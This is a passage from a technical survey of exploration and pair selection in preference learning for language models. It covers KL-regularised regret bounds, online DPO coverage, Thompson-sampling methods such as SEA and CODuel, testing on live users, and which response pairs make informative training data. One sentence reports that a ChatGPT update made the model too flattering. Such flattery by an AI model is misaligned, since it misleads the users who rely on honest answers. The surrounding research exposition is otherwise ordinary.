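A small experiment by Wang and colleagues showed the same reversal. It had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and ran for 5,000 rounds at each of ten values of 1/β between 0.5 and 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism when the penalty was strong or moderate, but optimism did better as the penalty weakened. In each round, the program received a direct score for one response drawn from its own policy. It did not have the help of a reference response, so greedy sampling with comparisons might stay ahead of optimism at weaker penalties.

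For direct scores, the exponential factor is avoidable. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a single prompt with K responses. Its method adds an uncertainty bonus to each reward estimate, then samples from the regularised policy for those inflated rewards, so it is both optimistic and random. The method's regret is at most of order (K/β) × log²T, and the paper proves that no method can do better than (K/β) × log T in the worst case.

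They also found that the logarithmic rate disappears when the penalty is weak. Once 1/β exceeds √(T/K), the regret is again about √(KT), as it would be with no penalty. With 100 responses and 25,600 rounds, this happens when β falls below about 0.06. Many penalties used in practice are weaker than that, so the flat peak of the objective may not reduce regret much in those cases.

### Learning only which response is best

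Greedy methods have an easier task under Kang's temperature-zero regret, because only the top-ranked response counts. If the best response is better than every other by at least some minimum gap, total regret stays below a fixed number however long the program runs.

The gap makes this possible because a small error in the rewards can't change the ranking. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. If the chance of naming the wrong response started at 100% and halved every 50 comparisons, the program would do so only about 73 times in total, even if it ran for ever.

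But the fixed number can be enormous. For comparisons between two responses, it grows in proportion to exp(8B/β), where B is the largest distance between any reward and the reference policy's average. With a reward range of 1, B is at least 0.5, so the exponential factor is at least about 55 when β = 1 and at least about 10⁸⁷ when β = 0.02.

Kang's theorem for offline data, where both responses always come from the reference policy, has no such factor. The online proof therefore shows only that the updated policy stays close enough to the reference policy for the data to remain useful, not that updating the policy helps exploration.

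The minimum gap is also a strong assumption, because it must hold for every candidate reward function. Suppose that smoothly changing a model's parameters can switch its top-ranked response from A to B. At some point during the change, two responses must tie for first place, which makes the gap zero. The theorem can therefore cover a finite list of reward functions, but not an ordinary neural network whose top-ranked response can change as its weights change.

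Kang's simulation drew both responses from the current policy and used penalties of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The top-ranked response was almost always correct before round 100. The weakest penalty made the policy quite concentrated. With that penalty and the true rewards, the best response was about 300 times as likely as the runner-up for a prompt where their rewards differed by the average gap of 1.9.

This is a fair point in favour of greedy sampling, but the problem was easy. The program tried 47 randomly generated problems before it found one with a large enough gap on every prompt. All six responses were equally likely under the reference policy, and the same 25 unknown numbers determined the rewards for every prompt, so a comparison on one prompt helped with all the others. The simulation didn't test whether the program could find a good response that it rarely wrote.

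### Responses the reference model hardly ever writes

Kang notes that regularised training only reweights responses to which the base model already gives nonzero probability. In principle this restriction excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never be sampled, and sampling each token from only the few most probable makes many texts impossible.

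Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. The table shows how often the best regularised policy would write the good response.

| Probability under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

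With β = 1, greedy sampling explores well enough because there is little to gain from exploring. Even a program given the right answer would barely change its behaviour. With β = 0.02, the best policy would nearly always write the good response, but a program that relies on the reference policy to produce it may need a trillion samples. The main weakness in the argument that regularisation makes exploration unnecessary is that a penalty strong enough to keep greedy exploration safe also prevents the policy from making much use of what it finds.

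Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the problem with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. This coefficient is roughly the number of samples a program must draw from the reference policy before it sees a very good response. For the one-in-a-million response at β = 0.02, the coefficient is about a million.

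Up to constants, online DPO can need at least

min(coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β))

ratings, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Foster and colleagues credit this bound to Xie and colleagues, whose XPO method can avoid it by exploring deliberately. However, they proved that the same expression also limits computation. Any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model may have to generate at least that many, even if it chooses cleverly which ones to have rated. Deliberate exploration can save ratings, but the model must still write the response.

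Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws extra samples from the reference model to find informative responses and requests few ratings. This is useful because a million generated responses may cost far less than a million human judgements. The researchers also proved that methods that change only the training objective, as XPO does, can't match SpannerSampling's combination of few ratings and reasonable computing time. These results are theoretical and apply to a simplified model in which only the last layer learns.

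Under further assumptions, a program can explore token by token instead of waiting for a whole response. If a good answer needs 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, it writes the whole answer about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but each token is easy to find. The difficulty is telling whether a half-written answer is correct so far.

### How coverage can improve during training

The coverage coefficient describes the reference policy, but a program that samples from its current policy isn't limited to that coverage. Suppose the reference policy writes a good response 1% of the time, the response's reward is 1 point higher than the rest, and β = 0.2. The first 1,000 comparisons contain about 20 copies of it. If the program learns the rewards correctly, the next policy writes it 60% of the time, and the next 1,000 comparisons contain about 1,200 copies, without any bonus for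 uncertainty.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved that online DPO can improve its own coverage as it trains. In their analysis, each batch comes entirely from the latest policy. If the batch is large enough, the next policy falls within a region around the best one where coverage is better, so the following batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in every round.

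They compared this with learning from the starting policy alone. If C is their measure of coverage, R limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one, and ε is the target error, the numbers of comparisons needed are of order

offline: C/ε²

online: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε).

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 online. The formulas leave out constants, and the constant in the batch-size formula is about 2,800 even when the rewards are small, so these numbers don't indicate how many comparisons real training would need. But the result helps to explain why online training did so much better than offline training in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, even with random pairs. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, online DPO also outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

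The improvement can't start until a batch includes the good response, though. Kim and colleagues require each batch to be at least about as large as C, which can grow exponentially with R. If the reference policy in the example wrote the good response once in 100,000 attempts, a first batch of 1,000 comparisons would have only a 2% chance of including it. If the batch missed it, the policy would only get better at writing responses it already tended to write.

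Training each new policy relative to the previous one, instead of the original reference, lets it move further from that reference. Kim and colleagues point out that this compounds the effect of the rewards. Ten perfectly optimised rounds with β = 1 produce the same policy as one such round with β = 0.1. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the highest-reward response and loses the variety that was supposed to provide exploration.

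Their theory suggests using large batches of comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the policy must be precise, with smaller batches in between. They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to cover every direction in which rewards could vary. In theory, the method then doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage and needs only two rounds. But designing that distribution requires a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical when the responses are all the texts a language model could write.

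## Learning from live users and learning from paid raters

How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on who reads the responses. A chatbot's users want a good answer every time, so a system that learns from them should keep cumulative regret low. Raters are paid to provide information, so showing them a poor response does no harm if their choice improves the final model. In that case, only simple regret matters. Bandit researchers call this task best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines.

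### When the two aims choose different pairs

Suppose a tutoring chatbot can answer in three styles and has to show a student two of them. Style A has a known reward of 1 and style B a known reward of 0.9. Style C has a 10% chance of a reward of 3 and a 90% chance of a reward of −3.

Showing A and B gives the student an average reward of 0.95, but the program learns nothing from the choice. Showing A and C gives an expected average of −0.7, or 1.65 less. C beats A 88% of the time if it is good and 2% if it is bad, so it wins about 10% of the time overall. If C wins, the chance that it is good rises from 10% to 84%, and the program switches to it. Otherwise, the program stays with A. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected reward of each later answer rises by 0.11.

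With a paid rater, only the gain of 0.11 counts, so the program should show A and C. With a live student who will ask ten more questions, the total gain is 1.1, which is less than the loss of 1.65 from showing C, so the program should show A and B. Exploring becomes worthwhile at 15 more questions. Cumulative regret can therefore be low even when the program shows some poor responses, provided that enough later answers benefit. If what the program learned about C also applied to thousands of other students, showing C would clearly be worthwhile overall, but the student who saw it would still be worse off by the same amount.

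### Top-two Thompson sampling

Ordinary Thompson sampling suits live users better than paid raters. Russo (2016) explained in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* that the method eventually uses almost all its measurements on the option that already looks best. If one option has a 99% chance of being best, Thompson sampling tries the others in only 1% of rounds, so it takes a very long time to rule them out.

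Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, works like this:

1. Draw one plausible set of rewards and call the highest-ranked option the leader.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, measure the leader.
3. On tails, keep drawing new sets of rewards until a different option ranks first, and measure that challenger.

With a fair coin, the other options get about half the measurements instead of 1%. Russo proved that the probability assigned to wrong answers then shrinks exponentially, and at the best possible rate if the coin has the right bias. A fair coin achieves at least half that rate, so in the long run it needs at most about twice as many measurements as a coin with the right bias.

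Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022) proved in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* that a program can use the option with the best results so far as the leader, instead of getting the leader from a random draw.

A preference learner does not need to choose at random between the leader and the challenger, because the rater sees both responses. Double Thompson sampling with forced redraws, which Dwaracherla and colleagues used in 2024, in effect shows the two together.

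### SEA's two modes

Liu and colleagues built the choice between users and raters into their 2024 agent, SEA (short for Sample-Efficient Alignment). In both modes, the program picks the first response by Thompson sampling. The modes differ in how they pick the second:

- **Live users:** make a second draw, as in double Thompson sampling, so that both responses have a reasonable chance of being the best.
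- **Paid raters:** pick the response whose predicted result against the first varies most across the plausible reward functions, even if it is probably bad.

Suppose B is the first response, with an estimated reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A is slightly worse, at 0 ± 0.1, and C looks bad but has an uncertain estimate, at −2 ± 1. The user mode picks C as the opponent about 15% of the time and otherwise picks A. The rater mode always picks C, because C's predicted chance of beating B has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for A's.

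The full algorithm is intractable for a language model, so SEA approximates it in three places. It replaces the posterior with an ensemble of 20 small reward networks. It can't search every possible text for the highest reward, so it searches 20 responses drawn from the current policy. Finally, reward functions can't write responses, so it trains the policy to write good ones, using DPO or a similar method.

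After the first 1,000 comparisons, about 30% of the policy's training labels come from randomly chosen reward networks instead of the rater. This makes the policy more likely to write responses that individual networks rank highly, so the 20 candidates include more of the kind of response that Thompson sampling selects. The reward networks learn only from the rater's choices.

### How SEA performed

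Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 50,000 comparisons. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), and ran each experiment three times. The rater was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always gave the same answer to the same pair.

SEA did better than offline training and passive online training at every model size and with every training method. With DPO, it needed between a fifth and half as many comparisons as passive online training to reach the same win rates. It also beat XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, and APL, which selects pairs by the gap in DPO's implicit reward. XPO was slightly better than passive sampling on the smallest model but worse on the larger ones. APL learned much faster than passive sampling on the smallest model, but the two were almost equal on the largest.

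The ranking of the baselines changed when GPT-4o mini acted as the rater and its answers varied. APL started well but passive sampling overtook it, while XPO finished ahead of passive sampling. SEA still came first, so its advantage is more convincing than any ranking of the other methods.

In further tests with the smallest model, Liu and colleagues removed parts of SEA one at a time. Selecting pairs with the reward networks and training the policy on labels from those networks both helped. A version that left the language model unchanged, as in the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward networks had converged.

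### Swapping the modes

The most relevant experiment tested both modes and a rule that picked the most uncertain pair. For each, it measured the quality of the responses shown during learning (online), which live users would care about, and the quality of the latest model on new prompts (offline).

| Rule | Responses shown during learning | Latest model |
|---|---|---|
| SEA, user mode | Best | Worst |
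| SEA, rater mode | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

The user mode gave users the best responses but produced the weakest model. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it explores less and because it usually pairs two similarly good responses, which give DPO a weaker training signal. The second reason has little to do with exploration, so some of the rater mode's advantage might disappear with another training method. The test used one small model and one task, but it supports the theoretical argument that a developer should choose the rule based on whether live users or paid raters see the responses.

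SEA is now mainly of historical interest because its models and task were modest even in 2024. Singhal and colleagues' AERO matched or beat it in 2026 with fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues assumed that only the final model mattered and chose pairs purely by uncertainty. Nobody has repeated the swap of modes with a current large model or with real users.

### Finding the best policy from old and new comparisons

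Paid comparisons often add to a dataset that a company already has. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study this case for tasks with several steps, such as a long conversation. The rater compares two whole sequences of actions, and only the final policy counts. Their method, PSPL, works as follows:

1. Use the old comparisons to form beliefs about the rewards and about how the environment responds to actions.
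2. Draw two versions of the rewards and the environment from those beliefs.
3. Work out the best policy for each version and run each policy once.
4. Ask the rater which sequence is better, update the beliefs and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, return the best policy for the most probable rewards and environment.

The method also allows for the rater's competence, which depends on how well the rater knows the true rewards and how consistently they choose.

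Agnihotri and colleagues describe the method as inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, but it makes two independent draws and doesn't force them to differ. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same selection step. As the beliefs narrow, the two draws produce the same policy more often, which Russo's redraws were meant to prevent.

The paper proves a bound on simple regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K new comparisons, so quadrupling K halves the bound. The bound also falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons, which is hard to believe as stated because the formula ignores which actions those comparisons cover. For a choice among a million unrelated actions, 100 old comparisons by a perfect rater would reduce the bound to about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they could have involved at most 200 of the actions.

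For larger problems, PSPL approximates each random draw by adding noise to the starting beliefs and refitting the model to a random part of the data, with about 75% of the new comparisons and 60% of the old ones. On two standard control tasks, this version had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and another earlier method, though the second comparison was uneven because that method received none of the old data. PSPL also earned higher rewards than dueling posterior sampling in an image-generation test.

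### Learning a new user's taste from earlier users

Exploration is harder to justify in personalisation because a user may leave before benefiting from it. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) tested a way to spread exploration across users. A simulated tutor had six teaching styles, including proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Students arrived one after another, and each asked 24 questions. For every question, the student saw answers in two styles and picked one.

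CODuel uses completed sessions to estimate how preferences vary across students, and starts each new student from those estimates. It then scores every pair of styles by its expected regret on the current question plus the expected regret over the student's remaining questions, allowing for what the choice would reveal. This is the same trade-off as in the example of styles A, B and C. On the last question, exploring has no further benefit, so the program shows the two styles with the highest estimates.

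Even a program with perfect information about each student would have to show a second-best answer. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable regret, then measure how much of the remaining regret each method removes compared with random pairs. The three groups contain students the team had not used while designing the method.

| Method | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
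|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoLSTIM (random noise, each student separately) | 33% | 28% | 28% |
| HierTS (Thompson sampling with a shared average) | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| CODuel without learning from other students | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |

Most of the gain came from sharing information. Looking ahead to later questions reduced regret by only 0.5% on the students used for development, which could easily be due to chance. The lower scores for Thompson sampling don't show that randomness was the problem, because HierTS also learns only the average student's preferences, not how students vary around that average. CODuel did much worse too when the team removed that variation.

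Sharing information across students helped later students more, reducing regret by 14–16% for the first quarter of students and by 27–31% for the last quarter. But in one simulation where students had nothing in common, unrestricted sharing raised regret by 13%, so CODuel uses shared information only when doing so has predicted earlier students' choices better than learning from each student alone.

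A language model simulated all the students, so no real student used the tutor. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 70%, which makes the simulated choices plausible. Puech and colleagues warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

### What chat products tell their users

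Companies ask live users to compare responses. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for developers, users may occasionally see two responses side by side. If they vote, Google records the conversation, both responses, the choice and technical details such as the model's settings. Google describes feedback as voluntary and asks people not to give it on sensitive conversations.

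In May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI described how it tests new models. Once a model passes safety checks, the company tries it on a small number of users and looks at ratings, usage and side-by-side preferences. A user's post on the company's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the on-screen notice: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT."

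Liu and colleagues present a similar ChatGPT screen as an example of strategic exploration, but the companies' public descriptions don't establish that. They are at least as consistent with a simple test of one model against another as with a rule that selects uncertain responses. Neither company explains how it picks the two responses, so users can't tell whether the system predicted that one would be worse.

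Live users' preferences can also influence a product without changing the language model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that decided which model should answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred the responses and when they switched models. It later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

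Choosing a response may affect a user's privacy. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if users give feedback, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. The article gives thumbs up and thumbs down as examples, and a side-by-side choice presumably counts too.

Comparisons also take users' time, which regret doesn't measure. In *Stupid Feature*, another forum post, a user complains of having to choose between nearly identical answers, or between two wrong ones. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes a user who often skips the question or picks at random when in a hurry. These are individual complaints, so they can't show how common the problem is. But if 30% of users picked at random, a true preference of 73% would look like 66%, and the system would need about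 twice as many comparisons to detect it.

### A randomised trial in a shopping mall

Published trials of deliberate exploration on the public are rare. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, used Thompson sampling to adjust how a small guide robot spoke to visitors in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot had six settings, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. It had more than 1,400 encounters over 12 days. Each encounter counted as a success or a failure, and visitors didn't compare responses. The team ran the experiment with three definitions of success.

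One definition of success required the conversation to end with a goodbye or thanks. The robot tried every setting five times, then used Thompson sampling for the next 450 encounters. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech never succeeded. Because Thompson sampling favours settings that have worked, the robot used these two in only 17 of its 480 encounters, compared with about 160 if it had chosen settings uniformly at random.

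However, when success meant at least two exchanges, fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate, at 60%. Exploration can find what scores well, but it can't establish whether the score measures the right thing. The team also collected data with uniformly random settings but decided not to compare the two sets directly, because most of the random-setting encounters took place on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays.

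### Where exploration should stop

Song and colleagues tried all six settings themselves before the trial and agreed that they were natural and safe. A research ethics committee approved the study, and visitors could have themselves removed from the video data. OpenAI similarly runs safety checks before testing a model on users. Both follow the principle of removing dangerous options first and exploring only among the rest.

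It is easy to check all six speech settings, but impossible to check everything a language model might write. A filter can check each response, but exploration may show users more of the harmful responses it misses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and gets past the filter. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, and a set of 16 candidates about 1.6% of the time. If harmful responses are also unusual, a rule that looks for uncertainty could pick one nearly every time it is among the candidates, making users about eight times as likely to see one.

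An average such as regret can also hide serious harm. Bad medical advice to one person might barely change the average over a million better answers, but that person didn't agree to the trade-off. For questions where a bad answer could do serious harm, a developer could turn exploration off for live users and send uncertain responses to qualified raters instead. Raters need some protection too, since simple regret doesn't include the harm of reading disturbing material.

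For lower-risk choices such as teaching style, Puech and colleagues recommend letting students see and change the persona that answers them. This would give users more information than asking them to pick the better response, and let them end an experiment that isn't working for them.

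## Which response pairs make good training data

Whether a student or a paid rater makes the choice, it ends up as one line of training data: a prompt, a winner and a loser. Such a line can be good in four separate ways:

- **Information:** the choice narrows down the possible rewards.
- **Coverage:** the pair shows a kind of response that the data lacks.
- **Label reliability:** another rater would probably pick the same winner.
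- **Response quality:** the responses, and the winner in particular, are worth imitating.

Few pairs are good in all four ways, and a selection rule that improves one often worsens another.

### The information in one choice

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. For a pair with feature difference ψ, the first response wins with probability p = σ(θ·ψ). Let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice is then

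y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)ψ. Differentiating again removes y and leaves −p(1 − p)ψψᵀ. Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data pins down unknown numbers, is this curvature with the sign reversed:

information in one comparison = p(1 − p) × ψψᵀ.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) adds this up over all the comparisons. With enough data, the inverse of the total approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ.

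The factor p(1 − p) depends on how predictable the choice is.

| Reward gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one at a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 14 |

For a given difference in features, evenly matched pairs are therefore the most informative. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The matrix V used in the optimistic rules sums ψψᵀ without this factor, so it weights lopsided and evenly matched pairs equally.

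Near-duplicates are also evenly matched, but their ψψᵀ is tiny. Suppose raters value accuracy and warmth equally. One answer is accurate but cold and the other is warm but inaccurate, so ψ is (1, −1). The gap is zero, and the choice is good evidence about which quality raters value more. If two answers differ a tenth as much in each quality, the gap is still zero and p(1 − p) is still 0.25, but ψψᵀ is 100 times smaller. It would take 100 of these comparisons to provide as much information as one of the first kind.

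Picking the closest pair is therefore a bad rule. If two responses differ in only one feature, with a weight of 1, the gap x equals the feature difference and the information is x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is zero for a tie and highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. The ideal pair has large feature differences whose effects on the gap nearly cancel out.

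### Covering every direction

A single comparison provides information only along the direction ψ. It can't show how much raters care about features on which the two responses match, so a program has to choose its pairs as a set.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the batch of pairs whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is close to zero if the batch gives little information about some direction. Shen and colleagues compared two versions of this method with six other rules for training reward models. They used prompts from Anthropic's dataset, responses from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model as the rater. The D-optimal versions learned fastest and varied least between runs, beating both the rule that picks pairs with predictions closest to 50% and the rule that pairs the predicted best response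 with the predicted worst.

Not every direction matters equally for the final policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proved upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short after n comparisons. Up to constants, both are proportional to

(1/n) × trace(I × Σ⁻¹),

where Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the compared pairs and I measures how much the best policy's own responses vary in each direction. If the directions are independent, the trace is a sum of each direction's importance divided by its share of the comparisons.

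Suppose two directions have importances of 0.9 and 0.1. Splitting the comparisons equally gives 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2. The best split is 75% to 25%, which gives 1.6 and so saves a fifth of the comparisons. Giving the less important direction only 1% gives 10.9, so nearly neglecting a direction wastes far more comparisons than splitting them equally.

Han and colleagues turn this into a randomised rule. Before labelling begins, the program uses the starting model to calculate the best probability of selecting each pair, then draws pairs with those probabilities. In simulations, this worked better than choosing pairs uniformly at random. Drawing pairs according to the reference policy worked poorly and barely improved with more data, because that policy kept repeating a few common responses. The rule also did better than arbitrary selection when the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia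 model on Anthropic's data, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the team had to label at least half of the 160,800 available pairs in the two results it highlights.

Coverage also limits what DPO can teach directly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) both analyse a simplified model in which responses are unrelated. In that model, DPO has no signal to promote an excellent response that appears in no comparison. Real models generalise a little. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single pair, most other responses kept nearly the same probability, but one that resembled the winner became more likely. With a large dataset, these side effects interfered with one another, and many winners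 became less likely after training.

### Where raters are least consistent

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two independent raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at a gap of 0, 21% at a gap of 2 and 3.5% at a gap of 4. This probability is twice the p(1 − p) factor in the information formula, so the most informative comparisons are the ones raters disagree on most. A developer who removes every pair with split votes also removes much of the information.

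People's judgements follow this pattern, though the measurements are small or indirect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. Only 29 comparisons were in the "slightly better" group, so the difference could be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared raters in HelpSteer3 with colleagues who had all preferred the same response. A rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with the colleagues if the colleagues' preferences were strong. Leaving out cases where the colleagues disagreed with each other probably makes this difference look smaller than it is.

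The information formula already accounts for Bradley-Terry noise, but some raters also answer carelessly, and comparisons between lopsided pairs then lose the largest share of their information. If raters choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a comparison at a reward gap of 0 keeps 81% of its information and one at a gap of 4 keeps only 23%. When the lower-reward response wins in a lopsided pair, that result is more likely to come from a careless answer than to reflect the rewards.

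Other mistakes affect close pairs most. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that raters' bias towards one position on the screen was especially high when they called the winner only slightly better. A bias worth 0.3 points of reward would give the response in the favoured position a 57% chance of winning against an equally good one, but would hardly change the odds when the gap is 4 points. Showing the responses in random order stops the bias from favouring any kind of response, but it doesn't recover the lost information. Raters may also fail to notice small differences, in which case a close pair is worth less than the formula suggests.

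A reward model's predictions may not show which pairs people will disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward gaps between the two responses whether raters agreed or disagreed. A rule that avoids pairs with small predicted gaps will therefore still select many pairs that raters disagree about.

Recording the strength of each preference can work better than discarding weak preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among four raters to measure preference strength and improved a reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3 percentage points. The time raters took to answer was not a useful substitute. Reliable labels matter more in a test set, because a wrong label there penalises a correct model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on preferences that raters called strong.

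### How sampling affects the speed of DPO

Even with perfect labels, the choice of pairs affects how quickly training corrects the policy. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) studied this effect with exact gradients, where every update uses the true preference probabilities and has no sampling noise. They measured the largest difference between a true reward gap and the gap implied by the policy.

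If the program samples all responses uniformly, convergence is linear, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each update. The paper's mixed sampler adds pairs in which the program draws one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), where r is the response's reward. Convergence is then quadratic, so each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. In practice r is unknown, so a second version uses DPO's implicit reward instead. The table gives the proven upper limits on the error for rewards between 0 and 1.

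| Updates | Uniform | Mixed, implicit rewards | Mixed, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

The formulas after T updates are 0.588^T, 0.611^(2^T − 1) and 0.5^(2^T − 1). Shi and colleagues also proved that uniform sampling can't do better than linear convergence on one three-response problem, so the difference isn't just due to a weakness in the proof.

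The mixture works because DPO corrects lopsided pairs too slowly. Its push on a pair is the true win probability minus the predicted one, which is roughly p(1 − p) times the error in the gap. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/[p(1 − p)] cancels that factor, and

1/[p(1 − p)] = 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap).

The uniform pairs supply the 2, and the reward-weighted pairs supply the rest. All the errors then shrink at the same rate, and a suitable step size removes all but a small remainder.

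This sampler favours lopsided pairs, the opposite of what the information formula recommends, but the two results concern different problems. The formula applies when each label is a noisy observation that costs money, whereas Shi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the program already has the preference probabilities and only needs to update the policy. The sampler also favours lopsided pairs only mildly, giving a gap of 1 just 27% more weight than a tie.

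With noisy gradients, the quadratic rate disappears. The mixed samplers still reduce the error quickly to about 14 times the noise level, but nobody has proved that uniform sampling does worse under noise. In language-model tests on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, a practical version of the mixed samplers won 80.7% of comparisons with the starting model after three rounds. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave 78.3%, and drawing both from the reference policy gave 73.3%. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. Most of the improvement over reference-policy sampling came from using the current policy, and the mixed version's further 0.9-point gain on the second dataset was within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

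### Good winners or clear contrasts

Pan and colleagues tested whether DPO depends more on the chosen response or the rejected one. They started with a supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one response in the pair at a time. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, averaged over three runs, for training on UltraFeedback prompts.

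| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Best | Middle | 34.2 |
| Best | Second worst | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so the team ran a separate test to distinguish the effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses were fixed.

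In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu 3 model and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Their chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was no better overall than the model being trained, and their rejected responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. DPO on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o selected the chosen responses from the outputs of much stronger models, gave 63.0.

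They explain this by suggesting that a model can learn the direction of the difference between two responses and go further in that direction than either response does. In a deliberately artificial test, they trained a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but using DPO to make it prefer those answers over answers with two headings raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Preference training can therefore also greatly exaggerate an accidental difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

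Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found that results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response also mattered, but only until it matched that of the model being trained. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse, perhaps because DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than its own.

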